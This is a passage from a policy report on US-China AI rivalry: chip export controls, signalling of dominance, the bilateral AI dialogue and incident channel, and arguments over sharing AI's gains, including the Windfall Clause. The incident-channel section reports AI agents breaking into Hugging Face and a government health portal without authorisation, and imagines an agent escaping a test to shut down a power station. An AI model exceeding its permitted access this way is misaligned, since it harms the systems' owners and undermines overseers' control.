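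In November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington announced interim rules that further limit China's access to advanced semiconductors, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. On his return, Trump said that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and could accept selling it none. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he also gave the main argument for selling, which is that China would otherwise make the chips itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published after the summit, still lists licensed H200 sales as an exception to the controls.

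Suppose Chinese companies buy $20 billion of H200s. The American government receives $5 billion, Nvidia keeps the rest, and China gets computing power sooner than it otherwise would have. A government that cared only about denial would refuse the deal, but one that wanted primacy might accept it if the chips were old enough to preserve its lead and cheap enough to take customers from Huawei. American conduct therefore fits primacy better than strict denial, although it also fits a divided government. KJZZ reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours selling chips to China, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is more hawkish.

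China's response is good evidence that it means what it says about self-reliance. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in December that he did not know whether China would accept the H200 even if Washington allowed it. Refusing foreign chips guarantees customers for domestic chipmakers but slows Chinese AI in the short run, so a government that only wanted to catch up as fast as possible would buy all the chips it could get.

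China also uses export restrictions to deny other states supplies, though its AI policy does not declare this as an aim. It suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that a separate, also suspended, Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States could come back into force that month, and that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new chip rules. The United States and China can therefore each restrict something the other's chip industry needs.

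### Open models and offers to other countries

Chinese companies have benefited the rest of the world by releasing open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. But releasing free models is also a sensible strategy for companies that are behind. It wins users who would otherwise pay an American company, and it gives up less revenue when a rival sells something better. If Chinese companies ever take the lead and then stop releasing open models, openness was probably a way of catching up. Leicht already sees signs that they are giving up openness.

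American officials think about openness in much the same way. The AI Action Plan encourages companies to release open models, partly because the models could become world standards and so have "geostrategic value". Users abroad would still benefit.

At the July 2026 Shanghai conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A partnership might be a training course or a data centre, so the number is a poor measure of what those countries will receive. The partnerships do show that China is competing with the American export programme for the same customers.

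Trump's remarks after Shenzhen seem to conflict with that programme. He said the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, and KJZZ reports that he announced penalties for those that try. American companies have been building abroad for years, including a huge AI campus in the United Arab Emirates, so a ban would be a sharp reversal. Other countries could still rent American AI, but only from machines in the United States. Middle powers would lose the leverage that Leicht hoped they could gain by hosting data centres, and could rely only on the American government's goodwill.

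### What a rival can learn from a slogan

A president who promises dominance may mean it. He may also be appealing to voters, courting allies who are deciding whose technology to buy, or bluffing to persuade a rival that it cannot catch up. Sullivan evidently meant what he said about a large lead, because the chip controls followed almost at once. Trump's intentions were less clear when he announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi in November 2026. He was under pressure over technology outages at home, and voters from both parties had just opposed unlimited data centre construction. He may have had those voters in mind as much as Xi.

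A rival can learn from a slogan even when it has several possible explanations. Suppose Chinese leaders think the American government could be one of two kinds. The first would leave China alone after winning, so W, the winner's prize as China sees it, would be 0.2. The second would use its victory to dominate China, and W would be 0.8. If they give the second kind a 25% chance, W averages 0.35, and the two-state example from the race models is still a trust dilemma. If the slogan raises that chance above one in three, W averages more than 0.4, and China should race whatever the United States does.

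The American president then declares that he wants dominance. Suppose a government that intended to dominate China would make this declaration 90% of the time. China's conclusion should depend on how often a harmless government would make the same declaration.

| How often a harmless government would declare for dominance | China's estimate that it faces the dominating kind | Average W |
|---|---|---|
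| 90% | 25% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 0.425 |
| 10% | 75% | 0.65 |

If every American politician talks this way, the declaration changes nothing. But in the middle row, where half of harmless governments use the slogan, the declaration still takes China past the point where racing is always its best choice. After the speech, inspections that might otherwise have stopped the race would no longer be enough. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a president who only wanted approval at home could make a race harder to prevent.

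A promise to share benefits has much less effect. A government would make it whether it intended to share or to keep everything, because either way it would like its rival to relax. If both kinds of government make the promise 95% of the time, hearing it leaves W at 0.35. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a player's announcement that he will cooperate carries no information if he gains from the other side's cooperation whatever he plans to do himself. This applies to the states in the two-state example, where each is better off if its rival pauses, even if it intends to race.

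Promises to share are also easy to make because governments don't have to keep them until the AI race is over. China, for example, could offer the world a public good in 2025 without giving up any technology that year. A government's refusal to say that others should gain may reveal more than a promise, because the government is passing up an easy way to reassure them.

Hostile statements are more believable than friendly ones for a similar reason. A government harms itself if its declaration frightens a rival into racing, so it probably has a reason for making one. It may mean what it says, or it may be trying to win votes. Because of the second possibility, the first row of the table may be the right one for an election year.

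### Whether governments listen to each other

Realists such as John Mearsheimer argue that no state can be certain of another's intentions, and that intentions can change with the next leader. Prudent governments therefore discount speeches and watch what their rivals are able to do. On this view, China would worry just as much about American data centres if every American document promised to share the gains from AI.

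Chinese reactions in 2026 give the realists some support. Asia Times reports that when Washington sought talks on AI, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the request to American fear of losing the race and expected tighter controls to follow. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that officials in Beijing see divisions within the American administration behind the latest chip rules. If so, they have a reason to cultivate Trump personally and less reason to treat any one American statement as settled policy.

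But governments cannot tell from capabilities alone how bad it would be to lose. The political scientist Alexander Wendt pointed out in 1995 that Americans feared a handful of North Korean nuclear weapons more than 500 British ones. AI is also harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, so a government that wants to ignore what other states say has less evidence to rely on than it did in the Cold War.

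Official aims can also shape capabilities. An executive order sets priorities for hundreds of officials, and a plan that treats denial as a security matter makes export controls easier to justify. Foreign governments have good reason to read such documents closely, even if they ignore the speeches. Rhetoric probably does affect W, but less than the table's bottom row suggests, and mostly when actions have already backed it up. The chip controls have done more to make American talk of dominance believable to China than repeating it has.

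### What the two presidents agreed in September

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI came up again when Trump met Xi at the Beijing summit in May 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had discussed working together on guardrails. When asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026).

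The September summit in Washington produced a more definite plan, which the White House set out in a fact sheet on September 25 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States and China would set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November, and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability.

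The Chinese side was also positive, as the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) shows. The White House claimed both sides had agreed to use Trump's term for AI, but Xinhua, China's state news agency, still used "AI" when it reported on the leaders' next meeting. More importantly, Xi called for safeguards that would keep AI under human control, while Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

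### How an incident channel might work

Berkowitz notes that the White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In a VOA article before the November meeting, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country without anyone ordering it. This had become a practical worry because nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

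Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems.

Each government would have to learn of an incident before it could tell the other. Triolo pointed out that both would need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other country, and would probably need technical staff to run the system.

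If an American AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a power station near Shanghai, China might take this for an attack, particularly if it already expected sabotage between AI rivals. A prompt call from Washington could prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered such an attack would also say it was an accident. To be believed, the Americans might have to hand over logs of what the agent did, and China could learn from them how capable American models were. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

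A channel like this could make AI safer without making states less eager to win. If better warnings cut the risk from a racer's win in the two-state example from 15% to 10%, joint restraint holds only up to a W of about 0.27, instead of 0.4, because racing is less dangerous. States that were going to race anyway are better off with the channel, but those that might have held back could be worse off unless the talks also reduce what each expects to lose by coming second.

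### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on November 10, Bessent described the American plans for the dialogue. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The direct channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

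He was frank about the limits. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the countries, and that their interests would not always coincide. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said at the same dinner that China's rejuvenation and making America great again "can complement each other", according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026). Xie was offering absolute gains for both countries, which are easier to agree on than which country should be ahead.

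Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

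VOA reports that neither side put the military understanding in any written statement after the talks. The understanding covers more than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which was only about nuclear weapons but which both governments put in writing. An unwritten promise about "major" military actions leaves each side free to decide later what counts as major.

At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails, "the two of us". He did not say what these would contain or when negotiations would take place. The two positions are compatible if he opposes global rules but accepts bilateral ones with China. Such an arrangement would suit the United States, as the leader in AI, and China, as the follower, but every other country would have to live with guardrails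 it had no part in writing.

The November exchange was therefore between the presidents, and it produced an oral understanding, a Chinese pledge to cooperate and an American announcement without a text. Press accounts do not describe a separate session of the technical officials who would have to decide what counts as an incident. Before the meeting, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

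### Avoiding accidents or dividing gains

The dialogue has come closest to addressing the distribution of gains in the September fact sheet, which uses the word "benefits". Neither government has said what the word means, and it could cover anything from shared medical research to access to models. Every item officials have described since then concerns testing, warnings or human control.

The United States and China do bargain over economic gains elsewhere. Their new Board of Trade is to identify $30 billion of goods in each direction for lower tariffs, but the goods must be "non-sensitive", which probably excludes the chips on which a lead in AI depends. Under the H200 arrangement, a percentage of income from AI hardware goes to the government of the United States, the country already ahead. Neither arrangement gives China, or anyone else, a claim on income from AI after someone has won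 the race.

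## Whether one beneficiary would be wrong

Whether anyone is entitled to a share of the gains is a moral question, and people who agree about the economics and the weapons can still disagree about it. Some philosophers think everyone is. One can object that the developer or its nation may rightly keep most of the gains, or that the world would be safer under a single leader.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom states the universal view as a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and be guided by moral aims that most people could accept. He suggested adopting it early, as a voluntary moral norm, so that it would have time to become established. The principle lets a company keep ordinary profits, up to a very high ceiling. But someone who thinks that inventors own what they invent would need a reason to accept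 it.

### Five arguments for a universal claim

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) try to explain why a single beneficiary would be wrong. Both work at Google DeepMind, though the paper gives only their own views. They begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Volvo, by contrast, let every other carmaker use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

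Their central claim is that everyone, including people who did nothing to develop advanced technology, is entitled to benefit materially from it. The benefit must be something a person can use, so a free AI doctor does not count in a village without electricity. Each of their five arguments combines a moral premise with a factual one.

| Argument | Moral premise | Factual premise |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Everyone has a right to essentials such as food, health care and schooling. | Advanced technology is necessary for providing these, or is the best feasible way. |
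| Global benefit | People who can do something extraordinarily good at minor cost ought to do it. | Sharing a transformative technology does enormous good at a comparatively small cost. |
| Circumstances of birth | It is unfair that some people are worse off through no fault of their own, and the fortunate should help to correct this. | Birthplace largely determines people's chances in life, and access to technology can change them. |
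| Tree of knowledge | Those who profit from a joint undertaking owe a fair return to everyone who sustains it. | Developers build AI from knowledge, data, labour and public services supplied by people all over the world. |
| Global economic institutions | Those who benefit from unjust rules, or have the power to help, should help to remedy the injustice. | The world economy is unjust, and technology is a powerful means of repair. |

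The human rights argument is probably the easiest to defend. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary for most basic rights, and that the argument no longer applies once people's rights are fulfilled. In Latham-Proença's model, even poor countries that get the boost from AI ten years late reach an average income of about $22,000. If they distributed that income reasonably well, a right to essentials would give them little claim to the much higher income they lost through the delay.

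The global benefit argument has no such limit, but it depends on sharing being cheap, and advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost of sharing should be measured against the good it does. This makes the premise much less attractive. A woman who gave away half her income to save a hundred strangers would pay little relative to the good she did, but few people would call the cost minor or blame her for refusing. The argument is stronger if the developer would still make a large profit after sharing.

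The argument from birth starts with the fact that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country, though neither child did anything to earn this difference. Still, unfairness may not oblige a stranger to correct it. A libertarian who follows the philosopher Robert Nozick could say that a developer who never harmed the child owes her nothing that anyone may enforce. One can also ask why the remedy should be technology instead of money. The paper's answer is that rich countries are not transferring enough money, and that access to earlier technologies such as electricity strongly influenced which countries prospered.

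The tree of knowledge argument avoids the libertarian objection by treating the benefit as a repayment. Nozick denied that people who passively receive a public good have to pay for it, but AI developers gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. But repayment should depend on contribution, so a developer would owe more to an American who spent 40 years paying taxes for university research than to a Malawian farmer, although the farmer needs the money more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept unequal shares, but argue that since nobody can trace every contribution, the best practical course is to spread the benefits to everyone.

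The paper's argument from economic institutions relies on three features of the world economy: people cooperate through it, sanctions enforce its rules, and it shapes people's lives whether or not they consent. Its conclusion is that the economy must meet standards of justice like those for a state. Some philosophers think these standards apply only within a single society, or that weaker standards apply between countries. A world with 150 million stunted children does badly even by the weaker standards. But the argument would lose much of its force if governments made the economy's rules fair.

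Together, the arguments support a pro tanto claim, one that has weight but can be outweighed, for example by a serious danger of misuse. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject an exclusive right to the benefits, but they allow developers to earn a fair return and some people to receive more than others. They do not say how much everyone else should get. A developer that kept 95% of an enormous gain might satisfy the claim if the other 5% transformed people's lives.

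### Priority for the developer or its nation

The most natural argument for letting developers keep the gains is that they deserve them, because engineers did difficult work and investors risked their money. How much they deserve depends partly on what would have happened without them. If a rival was four months behind, the winner gave the world AI four months early. That could save a great many lives, but it is worth much less than all the income AI will ever produce. The argument also gives the developer's country little claim to the gains, because most Americans, for example, have done no more to build AI than most Kenyans, apart from paying taxes.

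The strongest argument for letting one party keep all the gains is that it owns the AI. A libertarian can say that a company owns its AI if it paid for its chips and staff and cheated nobody, whether or not it worked hardest and however much other people need the AI. Similarly, a company that invents a drug and keeps it leaves the sick no worse off than before. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that property imposes duties on everybody else, and that it is hard to explain how one party's invention could bind billions of people who never agreed to it. But this objection would also count against owning ordinary things, such as a bicycle. A better, narrower reply is that owning one AI doesn't give anyone the right to stop others from building their own. A state or company that stayed ahead by sabotaging its rivals' laboratories could not defend this as a use of its own property.

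A nation's best argument for keeping the gains from AI is that its government has special duties to its citizens. The government taxes them, can send them to war and, in a democracy, answers to them at elections. A president who gave away half the gains without asking the voters would arguably be abusing their trust, as a parent would by giving away the family's savings.

Such duties justify putting citizens first, but how much priority they justify depends on how rich those citizens already are. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay on what AI could achieve, puts income per person at about $75,000 in the United States and $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. If the assumption holds, an extra dollar is worth 37.5 times as much to the average person in sub-Saharan Africa as to the average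 American. An American government that gave a citizen's welfare ten times the weight of a foreigner's should therefore still send some money there, while one that gave it 50 times the weight should not. If AI made Americans ten times richer and left African incomes unchanged, the ratio would rise to 375, and both governments should share. Waste and corruption would lower these ratios, but the case for keeping everything would still weaken as the gains grew.

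A government may also refuse to supply things that would help a hostile state attack its citizens. This gives the United States a good reason to withhold military AI from China but no reason to withhold a malaria vaccine from Malawi.

### Democracies first, then everyone

Someone could reject all of these claims to priority and still want a single leader because that might produce the best result for everyone. In 2024, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, then offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

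The best reason for this plan is that without it, an autocracy might get the most powerful AI. It could then watch its whole population and would no longer depend on soldiers willing to carry out its orders. If it also overpowered other countries, people everywhere could lose their freedom with no obvious way to recover it. Democracies at least have elections, courts and a free press, so their mistakes are easier to correct.

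Amodei also thinks it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI did little for the developing world. But his plan uses the benefits as a reward for political support, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone has a claim to them. If a Malawian child has a claim to a vaccine, she does not lose it because her government votes with China. The problem is worse in an autocracy, where people cannot choose whether their government cooperates. A coalition could meet this objection by giving everyone medicines and other essentials unconditionally, and reserving extras such as the newest models for its supporters.

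*The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei, argues that his strategy is against American interests because only machines would win a race with China. Safe AI would remove that danger, but a more political one would remain. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei himself has become more worried about democracies. He still wants to arm them with AI, but "carefully and within limits", because AI needs so few operators that a government could get around the usual safeguards. He also compares a country without powerful AI, facing a state that has it, to mice at war with humans. That comparison is a reason to keep AI from dictators, but also for other countries to fear any sole holder, including a democracy.

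### A monopoly as protection against misuse

Another argument for a single leader applies even if the leader is no better than anyone else. If AI makes it much easier to attack than to defend, every additional holder adds to the danger. Suppose each holder of an AI that can design a plague has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a release each year. The chance of at least one release in ten years is about 1% with one holder and about 86% with 200 independent holders. One leader that stopped everybody else from getting such an AI could save millions of lives.

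This argument is stronger for biology than for computing. Amodei points out that a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. He is more hopeful that defence could keep up with cyberattacks if people invest in it.

Even in biology, the argument supports a monopoly on a few dangerous capabilities, not on income. A leader could keep the AI that designs viruses to itself and still give everyone the vaccines. The argument also holds only if the leader is less dangerous than those it denies the AI. Limiting the most powerful AI to a few holders helps against terrorists, but other countries need comparable AI to defend themselves against a conquering state, as Amodei also says. Two or three holders that watched one another might therefore be safer than one, even though each additional holder adds some risk of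 a release.

### Three test cases

Three imaginary worlds make these positions easier to compare. In the first, a generous hegemon makes everyone rich but can take the wealth back. In the second, every country gets an equal share of the income and its own unrestricted AI. In the third, the leading state holds fair elections at home but makes decisions that bind the whole world.

| World | Does everyone benefit? | Who could end this? | Who has a say? |
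|---|---|---|---|
| Generous hegemon | Yes | The hegemon | The hegemon |
| Equal division | Yes, until somebody misuses the AI | Any holder of a dangerous AI | Every country |
| Leader elected at home | If the leader's voters or government want it | The leader's government | The leader's citizens |

The generous hegemon satisfies the central claim of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh for as long as it keeps paying. They deliberately separate a claim to benefit from a right to a say in governing the technology, though they think there is probably such a right too. This world is wrong because everybody has to stay on good terms with the hegemon. A finance minister who depends on its payments will hesitate to criticise it, even if it never threatens her. The benefit is also insecure. If the payments have a 2% chance of ending each year, they have only about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years.

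If AI capabilities were divided equally, no state would depend on a hegemon, but all would be exposed to the risks taken by the least careful government. A claim to benefit from AI does not require equal capabilities. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept restrictions on knowledge that could do great harm, provided that developers deliver the benefits in other ways, such as finished medicines. But whoever decides what is too dangerous to share could use that power to protect their own lead, so restricting capabilities makes it more important who has a say in those decisions.

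The elected leader shows most clearly why having a say differs from receiving a benefit. Suppose it plans to cool the planet in a way that would improve the rains in North America and weaken the monsoon in India, and it fully compensates every Indian farmer. Nobody is poorer, but Indians could still object that Americans decided what would happen to the Indian climate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises two theories that support this objection. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise.

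A defender of the leader can answer that Rawls was writing about citizens, and Indians are not citizens of the United States. This is fair while the American government governs only Americans, but much less convincing once its decisions bind people abroad who can neither vote nor refuse. It is harder to say what should replace the arrangement. The claim to a say belongs to people, and some governments represent them very badly, so giving every government a vote would let dictators speak for people who never chose them.

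Pope Leo XIV makes both claims in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Berggruen Institute's *Pope Leo: AI wealth must be universally shared* quotes his claim to benefit, a warning that technology concentrated in a few hands contradicts the "universal destination of goods", the Catholic teaching that the world's goods are meant for everyone. According to the Catholic Herald's *Pope invokes justice to combat ‘anti-human vision’ in AI encyclical*, he also warns that making AI more moral will not be enough "if that morality is determined by a few". A hegemon could answer the first complaint, but not the second, by distributing money.

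### Who owes the benefit

Universalists still have to explain which states owe what. A claim on the whole world is worth little to a Malawian family if every government can say that another should pay. The five arguments all support a claim to benefit, but they differ on who owes it. Under the global benefit argument, it is whoever controls the AI, while under the tree of knowledge argument, it is the companies that profited from shared knowledge. Under the argument from economic institutions, it is mainly wealthy countries that gain from unfair rules, including some that have no leading AI company.

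Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two ways of assigning duties. On the institutional view, Malawi's government is responsible first, and if it fails or cannot act, the duty passes to richer states and others with the means to help. On the interactional view, the duty applies directly to everyone, including companies, but each has some freedom over how to fulfil it. Everyone should do a fair share, and may have to do more if others refuse.

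How much more a state should pay when others refuse is contentious. If ten rich states each owe $50 billion a year and three refuse to pay, the other seven would have to pay about $71 billion each to cover the total. They could reasonably complain that they were paying for other people's selfishness, but if they didn't pay, the poor would go without. A single beneficiary would remove much of this difficulty, because nobody else would have comparable means to pay. More concentrated gains make it clearer who should share them, but also make it harder for anyone to force that party to do so.

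### What would keep a leader benevolent

Defenders of a single leader have to explain why it would stay generous. Their best answer may be that generosity would be cheap. If AI raised world output to 100 times today's level of roughly $110 trillion, giving $20,000 a year to each of eight billion people would take about 1.5% of that output. Even a fairly selfish leader might agree to that. But rich countries on average give well under 1% of their national income in aid today, so a leader might not be generous even if it could easily afford to be.

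Good intentions at the start would not be enough, because governments change. Suppose each new government has a 95% chance of treating foreigners decently. The chance that at least one of ten governments fails to do so is about 40%. A small group might also seize power within the leading state. If abuse could become permanent, the character of the state's first government would matter less than the limits on what its worst successor could do.

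Most of the limits Amodei proposes protect the leading country's own citizens. He would ban mass surveillance and propaganda at home, and perhaps have branches of government other than the executive oversee the most powerful systems. To protect foreigners, he hopes for an international taboo on the worst abuses, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. A taboo has some force when other countries can punish those who break it, but little against a state that nobody can resist. Courts in the leading country could enforce foreigners' rights if its government continued to obey their rulings. Other states with comparable AI would be a stronger check, but then the leading country would no longer have a monopoly.

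## Agreements to share the gains

States could agree on how to share the gains while several of them still have a chance of winning, rather than rely on the winner's generosity. The agreement would have to specify what the winner owes the others and give them some reason to expect the winner to comply once it no longer needs them.

### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), GovAI's main study of the subject, sorts the proposals by what is shared: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or money.

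Development resources include computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of how to train a model. A country with enough of all these could build AI for its own languages, farms and hospitals without anyone's permission. But each is of little use without the others. A government that receives chips still needs engineers, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India were still there.

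Access to a finished model saves the recipient the cost of developing one, but using it still costs money. In January 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poor countries, but customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Lower prices would also not help people who are offline, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

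Money is the most flexible benefit, since the recipient can spend it on AI, clinics or roads. But it gives the recipient no say in how AI develops, and donors are often reluctant to pay. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations' aid target of 0.7% of national income.

| What the leader shares | What the recipient can do | Dangerous capability it spreads | How easily the leader can withdraw it |
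|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and training methods | Build its own AI | Potentially the most | Hardly at all |
| Computing power over the internet | Train or adapt models | Less, if the provider checks what users run | At once |
| Use of a model over the internet | Use the AI, within limits | Some, though filters and monitoring help | At once |
| An open-weight model | Use and modify the AI | More, because users can remove safeguards | Not at all |
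| Money | Buy whatever it needs most | Little directly | It can stop future payments but rarely recover past ones |

The leader has good reason to prefer benefits it can withdraw, because it can then cut off a user who tries to make a weapon. But it could also cut off a country that votes against it at the United Nations. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce others in this way. Money already paid is the best compromise in the table, since it is hard to take back and spreads little dangerous capability.

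### Sharing to get something in return

A leading state might also share its gains for selfish reasons. In a summary of the GovAI study, Clare, Manning and Dennis list several, including winning foreign markets before China does, persuading other countries to adopt common safety standards, and making it less damaging to lose the race. The Marshall Plan is an encouraging precedent, since the United States paid for part of Western Europe's recovery after the Second World War and gained stronger allies and customers.

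Suppose the United States gives Brazil cheap access to its best medical AI, and Brazil in return requires its data centres to report very large training runs. Both countries gain, and the balance of power between them barely changes. But if the United States wanted China to give up developing frontier AI, cheap access would not be enough. China would become dependent on a rival that could cut it off, so it would probably want real influence over the American systems or the means to defend itself against them, and the United States would then be sharing power as well as benefits.

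Current programmes are far too small for such a deal. According to Dennis and colleagues, the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI.

### The Windfall Clause

A company could promise to share its profits without waiting for a government. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a binding contract under which AI companies would donate part of their profits if these ever reached around 1% of world output or more. Its illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets.

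| Part of annual profit, measured against world output | Share of that part the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It donates nothing from the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of the profit. This would pay for a great many vaccines, but if ten billion people shared it equally, each would get only about $49.

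Signing early is cheap. If a company thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making that profit, its expected payment is about $488 million, and signing might immediately win it goodwill from employees, customers and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues use this argument to show that American directors could sign without neglecting their duty to shareholders. Signing would cost much more for a company already close to a windfall.

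Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to a model of an AI race and found that companies benefit from joining the agreement in a wide range of cases, and join more often when the race is more dangerous. In the simplest version of the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams choose complete safety once losing is worth half as much as winning. They could bring this about if each promised the other a third of the prize if it wins. Each team could then expect half of the prize on average, twice as much as if the winner kept everything.

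The Windfall Clause would have a weaker effect because the money goes to good causes and not to the rival, so it would make a race safer only if the companies cared about those causes. A 10% donation is also much less than a third.

### Who would make the company pay?

The company might be richer than most governments by the time a payment is due. In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), Saffron Huang and Sam Manning warn that such a company might overturn the contract, get around it or ignore it.

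Careful drafting would make the contract easier to enforce. It could give the claim to a single foundation, which would have a strong reason to sue over $488 billion, whereas billions of people with small claims would struggle to organise a lawsuit. The contract could also make the company pay the foundation's legal costs and could cover its subsidiaries, so that the company could not hide profits in them. But a court's ruling would have little effect unless a government was willing and able to enforce it.

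Huang and Manning think governments would probably break up or nationalise the company before it owed much under the clause. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue equal to about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the US government broke it up. A similar intervention would stop one company from taking everything. But if a government nationalised the company, that government would get the profits without having signed the clause.

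Their main criticism is that the clause does nothing until wealth and power are already concentrated. They prefer "predistribution", giving people a stake in AI before that happens, for example through shares in AI companies, pooled computing power, training and better internet access. They understate the donation the clause requires, saying that a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits. The schedule requires 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of the profits. Their criticism still holds, because the company would keep 82% of the profits and all of the control.

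Some kinds of predistribution would not last. A Kenyan who learns to write software with AI has an advantage only while companies still pay people to write it, whereas a share in an AI company could pay dividends even if nobody worked. If AI is likely to replace most labour, ownership therefore protects people better in the long term than training does.

### A bargain before anyone has won

Governments could make a similar promise to one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that the United States and China could each agree to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the AI race. It argues that both would rather be sure of controlling 20% of power and resources than have a 20% chance of controlling everything. They would have to agree before either side wins, because the winner would no longer have a reason to.

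Whether a state prefers a guaranteed 20% of the gains to a 20% chance of all of them depends on how much it values a larger share. In an example devised for this report, the value of a share is its square root, so a quarter of the gains is worth half as much as all of them. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of all the gains is worth only 0.20.

Suppose two states agree that the winner will keep 80% and give the loser 20%. The winner's share is worth 0.894 and the loser's is worth 0.447. A state with probability *p* of winning has an expected value of *p* without the deal and 0.894*p* + 0.447(1 − *p*) with it. At even odds, the deal raises each state's expected value from 0.50 to 0.67, even though the total gains from AI stay the same.

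| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected value without a deal | With an 80/20 deal | Largest loser's share the leader would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | Any share |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 52% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.04% |

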